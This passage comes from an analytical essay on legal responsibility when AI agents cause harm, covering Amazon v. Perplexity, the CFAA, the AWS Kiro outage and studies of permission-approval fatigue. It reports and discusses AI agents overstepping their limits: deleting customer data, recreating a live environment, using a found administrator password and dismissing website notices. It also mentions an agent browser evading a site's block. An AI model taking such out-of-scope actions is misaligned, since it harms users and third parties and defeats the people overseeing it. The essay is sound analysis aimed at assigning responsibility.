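The tribunal member found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He didn't examine how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, and he rejected the argument that the customer should have checked another page of the same website. If other courts reason this way, a wrong statement will be strong evidence of negligence.

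But *Moffatt* has limited weight. It is a small-claims decision from one Canadian province, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, providing neither information about the nature of its chatbot nor the contract terms it relied on. The case also concerned a plausible statement about a discount, whereas a customer who tricks an AI agent into offering a car for a dollar could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the offer.

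### What California stops a defendant from arguing

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred the defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

The definition of artificial intelligence covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. Dana's coding agent fits this definition, since it deleted files. The section doesn't define "used", so an employer that had banned AI agents might claim that only Dana had used one, although she was doing the company's work.

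The section doesn't make anyone liable. The customers still have to prove a wrong such as negligence, and the employer keeps its other defences. The law expressly preserves three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence about | What Dana's employer might still argue |
|---|---|
| Causation | Dana deleted the folder by hand, or the files were already lost |
| Foreseeability | No reasonable company could have expected this kind of harm |
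| Comparative fault of another person or entity | An attacker planted the instruction, or the vendor supplied an unsafe product |

An employer that is barred from arguing that the AI agent acted by itself may still be allowed to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. This could bring the barred defence back in another form, but the employer can't rely on the software's autonomy alone, because foreseeability depends on what the employer knew and could have expected. The customers can respond with published incidents, test results and the vendor's own warnings.

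Comparative fault means dividing responsibility by percentage. Suppose a customer spends $40,000 recreating lost files. A jury assigns 70% of the fault to the employer, 20% to an attacker who planted the instruction, and 10% to the customer, who had ignored advice to keep copies. The customer's share reduces the award to $36,000. For economic losses like these, California law lets the customer collect the full $36,000 from the employer, which can then try to find the attacker and recover $8,000. The jury presumably couldn't assign a share to the AI agent, because the agent is neither a person nor an entity that could pay.

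The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has moved in a similar direction. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan interprets the FTC's position as making companies responsible under consumer-protection law for what their AI agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not extend that far.

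Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its powers by penalising a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible if the company that uses an AI agent is responsible for more than the company that sells it. Dana's employer is a user, so the argument in the Rytr dissent does little to help it. But the FTC could act over the deleted files only if the deletion involved an unfair or deceptive practice, and the customers can't sue under the FTC Act.

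### The scholarly dispute

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Experts doubt that current US law covers AI agents that go rogue, and members of Congress are drafting bills. If courts have to work with existing law for now, the outcome will depend largely on which analogy they choose.

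Ayres and Balkin choose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the actor was thinking. The law sometimes uses subjective standards to protect human freedom. In the United States, for example, public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this protection to AI programs, which have no such freedom to protect and do not fear lawsuits.

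Kolt, who uses agency law only as a guide, would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. For the deleted files, this suggests that the employer, which controlled the AI agent's access, and the vendor, which controlled its design, should bear most of the liability, and Dana little or none.

Kolt also identifies a problem with borrowing the standard of care from agency law, which expects more of agents with special skills. A coding agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same work. Large developers might then avoid building specialised AI agents and leave them to companies with fewer resources and less reliable products.

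Desai and Riedl would begin with software controls. They treat AI agents as tools and use agency law to identify harms to prevent. They argue that much of the prevention can come from APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests to another. An AI agent can't complete a purchase unless the seller's system accepts it, and online commerce already has payment checks, refunds and ways to exclude dishonest traders.

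This works better for the order of parts than for the deleted files. The supplier can require a second confirmation for large orders, but no seller was involved when the AI agent deleted files from a folder on the company's own system. Even an API doesn't help if it accepts every request, as Railway's did in the PocketOS case.

Desai and Riedl also accuse Kolt of contradicting himself by recommending technical ways to monitor AI agents and then doubting that monitoring will work. The contradiction is smaller than they suggest, because monitoring can support a claim that the employer gave the AI agent too much access even if it leaves the cause of a particular command uncertain.

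Desai and Riedl's disagreement with Ayres and Balkin is also partly one of emphasis. They say Ayres and Balkin treat AI agents as unmanaged, but Ayres and Balkin want the law to require reasonable safeguards in design, training and use. Separate accounts and confirmation steps are safeguards of this kind, and the threat of liability gives employers a reason to pay for them.

None of this settles who should pay when the employer has installed every reasonable control and the AI agent deletes the files anyway. Ayres and Balkin allow for either negligence, under which the customers would get nothing, or strict liability, under which the employer would pay without fault. Kolt's criterion favours the customers because they had no control over the AI agent. So does the core idea that the Supreme Court identified in *BXB*, that whoever takes the benefit of an activity should bear the cost of wrongs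 committed in the course of it. But that idea is the policy behind vicarious liability, which the customers couldn't use without a human wrongdoer.

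## Unauthorised access: who the law treats as entering a computer

The supplier has lost no files, but someone took price lists from its portal during a session it regrets accepting. Besides negligence, it could allege unauthorised access, which in the United States is a crime and can be grounds for a civil suit. It would first have to establish who entered the portal: Dana, her employer or the company that provides her AI agent.

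The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking statute from 1986. For a typical civil claim, the supplier would have to prove that:

1. a person or company accessed its computer
2. they did so intentionally
3. they had no authorisation or exceeded it, and obtained information as a result
4. this caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

"Loss" mainly means the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing any damage. If an engineer costing $90 an hour spends 60 hours investigating the downloads, the supplier has lost $5,400 and passes the threshold. The supplier probably can't count the bargaining power it loses because a customer has seen its prices. Prosecutors can bring a basic charge without proving any minimum loss.

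Two cases shape what "authorisation" means. In *Van Buren* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the test is whether someone may enter that part of the system, regardless of their reason. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company used Facebook with its own customers' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the company needed Facebook's permission as well as the customers'.

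An AI agent that uses a valid login is like the sergeant. But if the website has objected to the agent, the agent's vendor is like Power Ventures. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tested which comparison fits.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet. It includes an AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out how the court understood the process:

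1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, fetches a page from Amazon.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any further request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the shopping without ever contacting Amazon. Amazon's own expert conceded that there were no direct requests, as PPC Land reports.

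According to Amazon's complaint, which PPC Land summarises, Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and identify its agents. It sued in November, arguing that a trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

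In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. She followed *Power Ventures* and found that customers' permission could not replace Amazon's, though she considered it a close question. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because the judge allowed a week for an appeal and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March.

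### Why the route of the requests mattered

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. It also rejected the idea that Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to get in, because it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The Assistant could not be the one who accessed Amazon either. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's explanation that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

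The court still had to deal with *Power Ventures*, in which, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judges had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and concentrated on whether it was authorised. The new decision makes access a separate requirement. If the vendor didn't access the website, it doesn't matter under the CFAA that the website had told it to stay away.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The same wording governs both civil suits and prosecutions, so reading it broadly to Amazon's benefit "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity gain access.

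The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this theory. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether a vendor with more control over its agent might count as gaining entry, whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and what Amazon could do under its terms of use.

For an employer, the practical question is which computer contacts the website:

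| Where the AI agent runs | Computer that contacts the portal | Who probably "accesses" it |
|---|---|---|
| In the browser on Dana's laptop | Dana's laptop | Dana |
| In a browser on the vendor's servers | The vendor's server | Unsettled, possibly the vendor |
| On the employer's own server | The employer's server | Unsettled, possibly the employer |

Dana's agent worked in her own browser, so her case is close to Comet's. But an agent running on a vendor's server could follow the same instruction and make the same download, and a different person would answer for it. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary in the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the route of access is therefore a poor long-term test. ChatGPT's agent, for example, already uses its own virtual computer.

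Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when operators must answer for their agents, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

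On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon could show that the requests took a different route from the one the judges described, it would undermine the factual basis of their decision. The new complaint relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). While the appeal was pending, the trial court scheduled the trial for 27 September 2027, according to MLex's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*.

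### Did Dana intend the access?

The decision shifts attention from the vendor to the user, which could be bad for Dana, but the Ninth Circuit decided only who accessed Amazon. It did not decide whether a user *intentionally* accesses every page that her agent chooses to visit.

For the ordinary price lists, Dana may not need that argument. Her account could open them, so under *Van Buren* the download was probably authorised even if she asked for it for a bad reason. Intent matters more if the agent entered an area her account could not open. Suppose the portal also has a restricted area with other customers' prices, and the agent got in with an administrator's password it found in a file.

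If Dana had told it to use that password, she would have intended the access. Having software type the password makes no difference.

The case is harder if Dana could have foreseen what the agent would do. She asks it to "find out what other customers pay", and it uses the password without asking her. She wanted the information, and she might have guessed that the agent would try the portal. That could make her careless, but Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude carelessness. The 1986 Senate report on the bill distinguished intentional acts of unauthorised access from "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones". A prosecutor would need evidence that Dana knew the agent would break in, or strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. The transcript of an earlier session in which the agent did the same thing would be such evidence if she had read it.

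If Dana had asked only for the test repair, nobody would have intended the access. Her computer sent the request, so she may be the one who "accessed" the portal, but she had no purpose involving it. Her position would change if she learned what the agent was doing and let it continue.

In this last case, quite possibly nobody has violated the CFAA, because Dana lacked intent, the vendor did not access the portal, and the agent is not a person. Perplexity argued that any intent belonged to the user because the Assistant acted only at the user's direction. This argument is reasonable for a shopping request, but it fails for an out-of-scope action, which nobody directed.

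### The employer as a "person"

The employer can also be a defendant. To define "whoever", the Ninth Circuit cited a provision that includes corporations and companies. That provision comes from federal firearms law, but the CFAA's own definition of "person" also covers companies.

US courts can generally attribute an employee's crime to her company if she committed it in the course of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If Dana intended no unauthorised access, she committed no crime to attribute to the company. The employer is at greater risk when a manager makes the decision, for example to keep agents running on the portal after the supplier has revoked the company's access. If the agents run on the company's server, the employer also can't argue, as Perplexity did, that its own computers never contacted the website.

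### Knowledge under the UK Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function if they intend to secure access to a program or data, that access is unauthorised, and they know this at the time.

The route the requests take would probably matter less in the UK. A vendor whose servers send an agent instructions on what to click is arguably causing a computer to perform a function, whichever machine contacts the website. The main arguments would be about whether the access was unauthorised and whether the vendor knew that it was.

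UK law can be stricter than *Van Buren* on authorisation. In 1999, the House of Lords considered the case of an American Express employee who had opened customer accounts not assigned to her. Her login worked for all of them, but her authorisation depended on whether the company had agreed to that access. A supplier could similarly argue that it had agreed to visits by Dana but not by her AI agent.

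Even so, Dana has a strong defence, because the offence requires her to have known that the access was unauthorised when she caused it. She started the agent to repair a test, before it had found any password. It is not enough that she ought to have read the supplier's rules on agents. For the deleted customer folder, the separate section 3 offence of reckless damage to data also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

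### Whether the user's permission should be enough

Websites have good reasons to want control over which agents enter. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" that website owners are best placed to prevent. *Power Ventures* uses the analogy of a bank, which can turn away someone carrying a shotgun even if a friend has given them permission to open the friend's safe deposit box. Amazon's more specific complaint about Muse, an AI agent from Meta, is that it doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords.

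Wu proposes the opposite starting point. An agent that follows its user's directions would be presumed to have the user's authorisation, unless the vendor used the session for purposes of its own. He gives three main reasons:

- Agency law lets people act through others, within the limits of the task they assign.
- Under *Van Buren*, someone who may enter should not lose that right because a website dislikes the software they use.
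- People need to know in advance what is a crime, and a user can't be expected to know which machine an agent runs on or whether the website has objected to it.

Wu also points out that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers' websites. Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity in the appeal and asked the court to reverse the injunction. The ACLU filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) with the Knight First Amendment Institute, and EFF filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Mozilla and others.

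Wu's presumption works well for a purchase that the user requested. It helps less with Dana's price lists, because the agent was serving neither her request nor, as far as anyone knows, its vendor's interests. His exception covers vendors that pursue their own projects, but he has no separate rule for an agent that strays from its task for other reasons. The websites' argument is also strongest here, since a user can hardly have permitted something she never asked for. But hacking law isn't necessarily the right remedy, because the website can set its own terms for customers.

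### Breach of the website's terms

A contract claim is more likely, because the supplier would not normally have to prove that anyone intended the breach. If the portal's terms ban AI agents, the supplier may only need to show that Dana's agent used the portal. The defendant would probably be her employer, if the employer is the customer that agreed to the terms. The supplier could close the account and claim compensation for losses that the contract covers, which may include losses that don't count under the CFAA.

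In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, for example, hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, won its argument about the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit in 2022, but the trial court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended when both sides agreed to a judgment against hiQ that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

Amazon's terms apply directly to customers. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a clause covering users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent" and argues that if anyone is breaking these terms, it is the customers rather than Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision left Amazon free to enforce such terms against its users. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

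Other claims fit Dana's case less well. In California, trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property, generally requires harm to the computer system, and one download of price lists would hardly slow a portal.

Relying on contract has a drawback for users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could face serious legal exposure if they don't check whether each service permits their visit. An AI agent increases this risk because it can visit dozens of websites during one task without its user reading any of their terms.

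Notices on the website don't fully solve this problem. In September 2026, Amazon began showing Muse users a popup stating that access by an unauthorised AI agent violates its conditions. If Dana's supplier did the same, her agent might close the popup and carry on without Dana seeing it. The supplier could still claim a breach of terms that the employer had already accepted. But to show that Dana or her employer knew the agent was unwelcome, it would do better to write to them directly.

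## Dividing responsibility among the people inside an organisation

Customers and suppliers will mostly bring their claims against Dana's employer. The employer then has to decide which of its people were responsible for the deleted folder, if only to prevent another deletion. Several people influenced what happened without touching Dana's laptop that afternoon. The employer can compare them by asking what each could have known beforehand and what each could have prevented.

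### What each person could know and prevent

| Role | What the person could know | What the person could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who gives the task | Her own request, and that nobody was watching the agent | Some misunderstandings, by stating limits |
| Person who approves a step | The command on the screen | That command, if the request reaches them in time |
| Person who sets permissions | Which folders each account can delete | Any deletion outside the folders the agent needs |
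| Named owner of the agent | Where the agent runs, its settings and its earlier mistakes | Use of the agent under unsafe settings |
| Security team | Incidents elsewhere, and which laptops run agents | Some risky set-ups, but rarely a single command |
| Senior management | How fast the company is adopting agents, and what it spends on controls | Pressure and shortages that lead others to skip precautions |

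Dana could have told the agent to touch only the source code. In one of the tests by Qu and colleagues, a statement like this sharply reduced overstepping. But she may not have known that the agent could delete the customer folder, since few employees have a list of everything their account can reach.

Nobody approved the delete command, so nobody filled the second role. If the harness had shown the command to Dana or a colleague, that person could have stopped it, as long as the command named the folder readably.

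The administrator who set the permissions had the most power over the outcome but may not deserve the most blame. The administrator may have given Dana access years earlier, when she had a good reason to use the folder, and may never have heard that a coding agent would run under her account.

The agent's owner should have passed on that information. An owner is an employee who decides where an agent may run and with which settings, and who can stop it. Dana's employer may not have one. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, describes a simulated crisis that her organisation, EqualAI, ran for senior executives. In the mock company, responsibility for oversight was "assumed rather than assigned". EqualAI promotes AI governance and published a roadmap based on the exercise, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures how common it is.

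The security team could have warned that coding agents were running on laptops with access to customer files, but it had little chance of stopping a deletion that took seconds. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold, which counted 59 incidents since July 2025. Security controls detected only 11 of them, and the median incident took 70 days to come to light.

Senior managers don't see individual commands, but they decide whether a team gets the time and money for backups and separate agent accounts. If the administrator had asked for a separate account and a manager had refused because of a deadline, the manager would be more responsible than the administrator.

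### What "user error" meant at Amazon

An outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025 led to a public dispute about these roles. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

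Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before acting.

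The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. GeekWire reports that several employees told the newspaper AI tools had been involved in another disruption, and that a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

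Both accounts of the December outage come from people with something to protect, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. But the accounts conflict less than they seem to. The sources said Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon explained what made the deletion possible and didn't address whether Kiro chose it.

Amazon is right that any tool with those permissions could have deleted the environment. But excess permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them, because an agent can choose deletion as a way to solve some other problem, whereas an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written it to do so.

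Even if "user error" is correct, the phrase could refer to several people:

- **The engineer** let Kiro work without checking its plan. This is a fair criticism if the engineer knew how far the permissions reached, but Amazon's own phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that the engineer may not have known.
- **Whoever configured the role** gave it permissions that the work didn't need.
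- **Whoever designed the approval process** let an engineer who was working through an agent make the change without a second person.

Amazon responded mostly by changing its approval process, making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That doesn't prove the old process was careless, since a company can improve its precautions after any accident. For this reason, US courts generally don't admit such improvements as proof of negligence.

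Management also influenced how engineers used Kiro. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and was tracking adoption closely. This gave engineers a reason to use the agent even if they would rather have made the change by hand, but it isn't evidence that anyone told them to skip checks.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) described an email in which a senior vice president reportedly planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. The next day, Fortune cited a Financial Times report that a reference to such changes had disappeared from a meeting document before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions of the document.

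Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements. It wrote that only one of the outages had involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this "user error", but this time added that its systems had allowed the error to have a "broader impact" than it should have. The engineer may have been too trusting, but whoever was responsible for the wiki and the tool also helped cause the mistake.

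### How much an approval proves

Suppose Dana had clicked "allow" on the delete command. Her employer could argue that she saw the command, could have stopped it and chose not to. This argument is strong only if people in her position normally read such requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to an occasional proposal than to a stream of commands. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

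Anthropic also directly tested attention to permission requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it used the study to justify replacing most requests with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. The environment does not easily explain the decline during a session, however, because it stayed the same throughout.

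Software workers describe themselves as more attentive than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 of them about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, and some respondents may have given the answer they thought they should. One interviewee complained that an agent loses its speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

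People also approve out-of-scope actions for reasons other than fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an assistant during a simulated day. In one group, 34 participants decided whether to allow each of 18 actions, described on screen in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and participants allowed these 40% of the time. Twelve of the 34 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

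Eighteen requests are hardly exhausting, so some participants may simply have liked the extra help. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. If Dana approved an extra step because she thought it useful, she made a real choice and should explain it.

Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions the assistant asked about. An employer that lets staff write their own rules may therefore end up with the same decisions at a different time. The comparison between the groups is less certain because Yan later added participants to this group without random assignment.

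Reviewers of finished code show a similar trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, mostly in the first half of 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable.

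Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the user's review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some overlap. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user who approves it allows whatever the script contains.

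An approval is therefore fair evidence against Dana if she saw a readable request to delete the customer folder and had time to consider it. It is much weaker evidence if the request was her sixtieth that afternoon or if the deletion was hidden in a script. The people who decided how many requests to show her, and in what form, would then be more answerable for the deletion than she would.

Adding a second reviewer, as Amazon did, helps only if that person pays attention. If two reviewers each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). A colleague who reviews only changes to live systems would see far fewer requests and could catch a much larger share of the dangerous ones.

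### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The person protects the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The case illustrates how the person closest to an accident can be partly at fault and still take more than a fair share of the blame.

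Dana risks the same treatment. She started the agent and her name is in the records, while the people who set its permissions and defaults are not in the log of the deletion. Whether her colleagues would blame her depends partly on what they know about the cause.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about harmful mistakes in a bank's lending team. The scenarios did not show which of the two team members was at fault. Participants gave a person 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. They did this even when they imagined themselves as the person. Nyilasy and colleagues favour the explanation that people see an AI as less free to act on its own and so assume the human was in charge.

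The result was different when participants knew who had done what. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user asks an AI to make money and the AI hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

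The two studies used different scenarios, but together they suggest that good records could protect Dana. Her colleagues may mostly blame the agent if a transcript shows that it chose the deletion, but they may assume that she was in charge if nobody can tell who chose it.

Blaming the agent only postpones the problem, because software can't answer for anything. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied where that blame goes next. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases that included an AI deleting business data, and 36% gave the AI itself some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had started from the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript:

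| | Victim | Company supplying the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B raised everyone's share in proportion, while participant C shifted fault from the company to the victim and the user. In 71 (73%) of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, participants increased the share of the user, the victim or both. In 27% of the 97, the increase was more than proportional, as with participant C.

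Dana would be the user in such a case. But the scenarios had no separate share of blame for an employer, so they can't show whether jurors would move the agent's blame to Dana or to her company. The participants also decided alone, without the discussion real jurors have.

Nguyen and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they asked participants whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to do so. A party that met more of these conditions than another received at least as much of the fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if fault had been divided at random. An investigator who sets out who could have prevented the deletion may therefore get a fairer judgement than one who only asks who started the agent.

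### Rules that name who must answer

Several frameworks try to settle responsibility before an incident:

| Framework | Who must answer | For what | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, each for their own part | Limiting what agents can do, and requiring human approval at important points | No penalty, because the framework is voluntary |
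| UK rules on senior managers in finance | A named manager for each area of the business | Taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches of financial rules in that area | The regulator can fine or ban the manager |
| UK company law | Each director | Using reasonable care, skill and diligence | The company can sue the director |
| Delaware company law, which governs many large US companies | Directors and senior officers | Making a good-faith effort to oversee the company and respond to warning signs | Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf |

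Singapore's framework fits Dana's case best. It calls for her employer to limit the agent's access and require approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data. It also warns that people come to trust automated systems too much, and recommends checking that human oversight still works. That check is as important as the approval itself, given how few dangerous commands the paid testers caught. The framework dates only from January 2026, and there is little evidence yet on whether companies that follow it have fewer incidents.

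The UK rules on senior managers have applied to banks since 2016 and now cover most financial firms. If Dana worked for a bank, the regulator could ask the manager responsible for technology what steps they had taken to control coding agents. A case from before AI agents shows how this can work. In 2018, the bank TSB moved to a new computer system and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a key supplier was ready, although he had not personally caused the technical faults.

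It is less certain whether these rules prevent harm. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, a large majority of firms said the rules had improved behaviour. But firms have a reason to give their regulator a favourable answer, and their opinions don't show whether fewer things went wrong.

Directors' duties are more general. *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Astris Law, argues that directors have a duty to oversee AI agents, and that a director who deploys agents without understanding what they can do is exposed to liability. As a warning, it cites the A$44.7 million that the hotel-search company Trivago had to pay over misleading claims involving its ranking algorithm. However, the company paid that penalty, and the article gives no example of a director who was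 personally liable for an AI agent's act.

One deleted folder would probably not make Dana's directors liable either. Delaware courts require bad faith, such as knowingly ignoring warning signs, not just an ordinary mistake in oversight. A board that had received several reports of agents deleting customer files and had done nothing would have a weaker defence. Astris Law recommends that companies first map where agents already operate, since the board is often "the last to know".

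Naming a responsible person can also create a new crumple zone. If Dana's employer made her team leader the agent's owner but gave him no power to change its permissions, he would take the blame for a risk he couldn't reduce. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent this by requiring organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Dana's coding agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

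## What the employee can be made to bear

Dana's employer could discipline or dismiss her, and it could also claim its own loss from her. An outsider such as the supplier could sue her directly. Different rules govern each of these consequences, so she could face one without the others.

### Dismissal in the UK and the United States

In the UK, an employee with enough service can ask an employment tribunal to rule that her dismissal was unfair. She normally needs two years' service, but only six months from 1 January 2027. If the employer's reason was misconduct, the tribunal applies the Burchell test, named after a 1978 case:

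1. Did the employer genuinely believe that she had committed the misconduct?
2. Did it have reasonable grounds for that belief?
3. Had it carried out a reasonable investigation?

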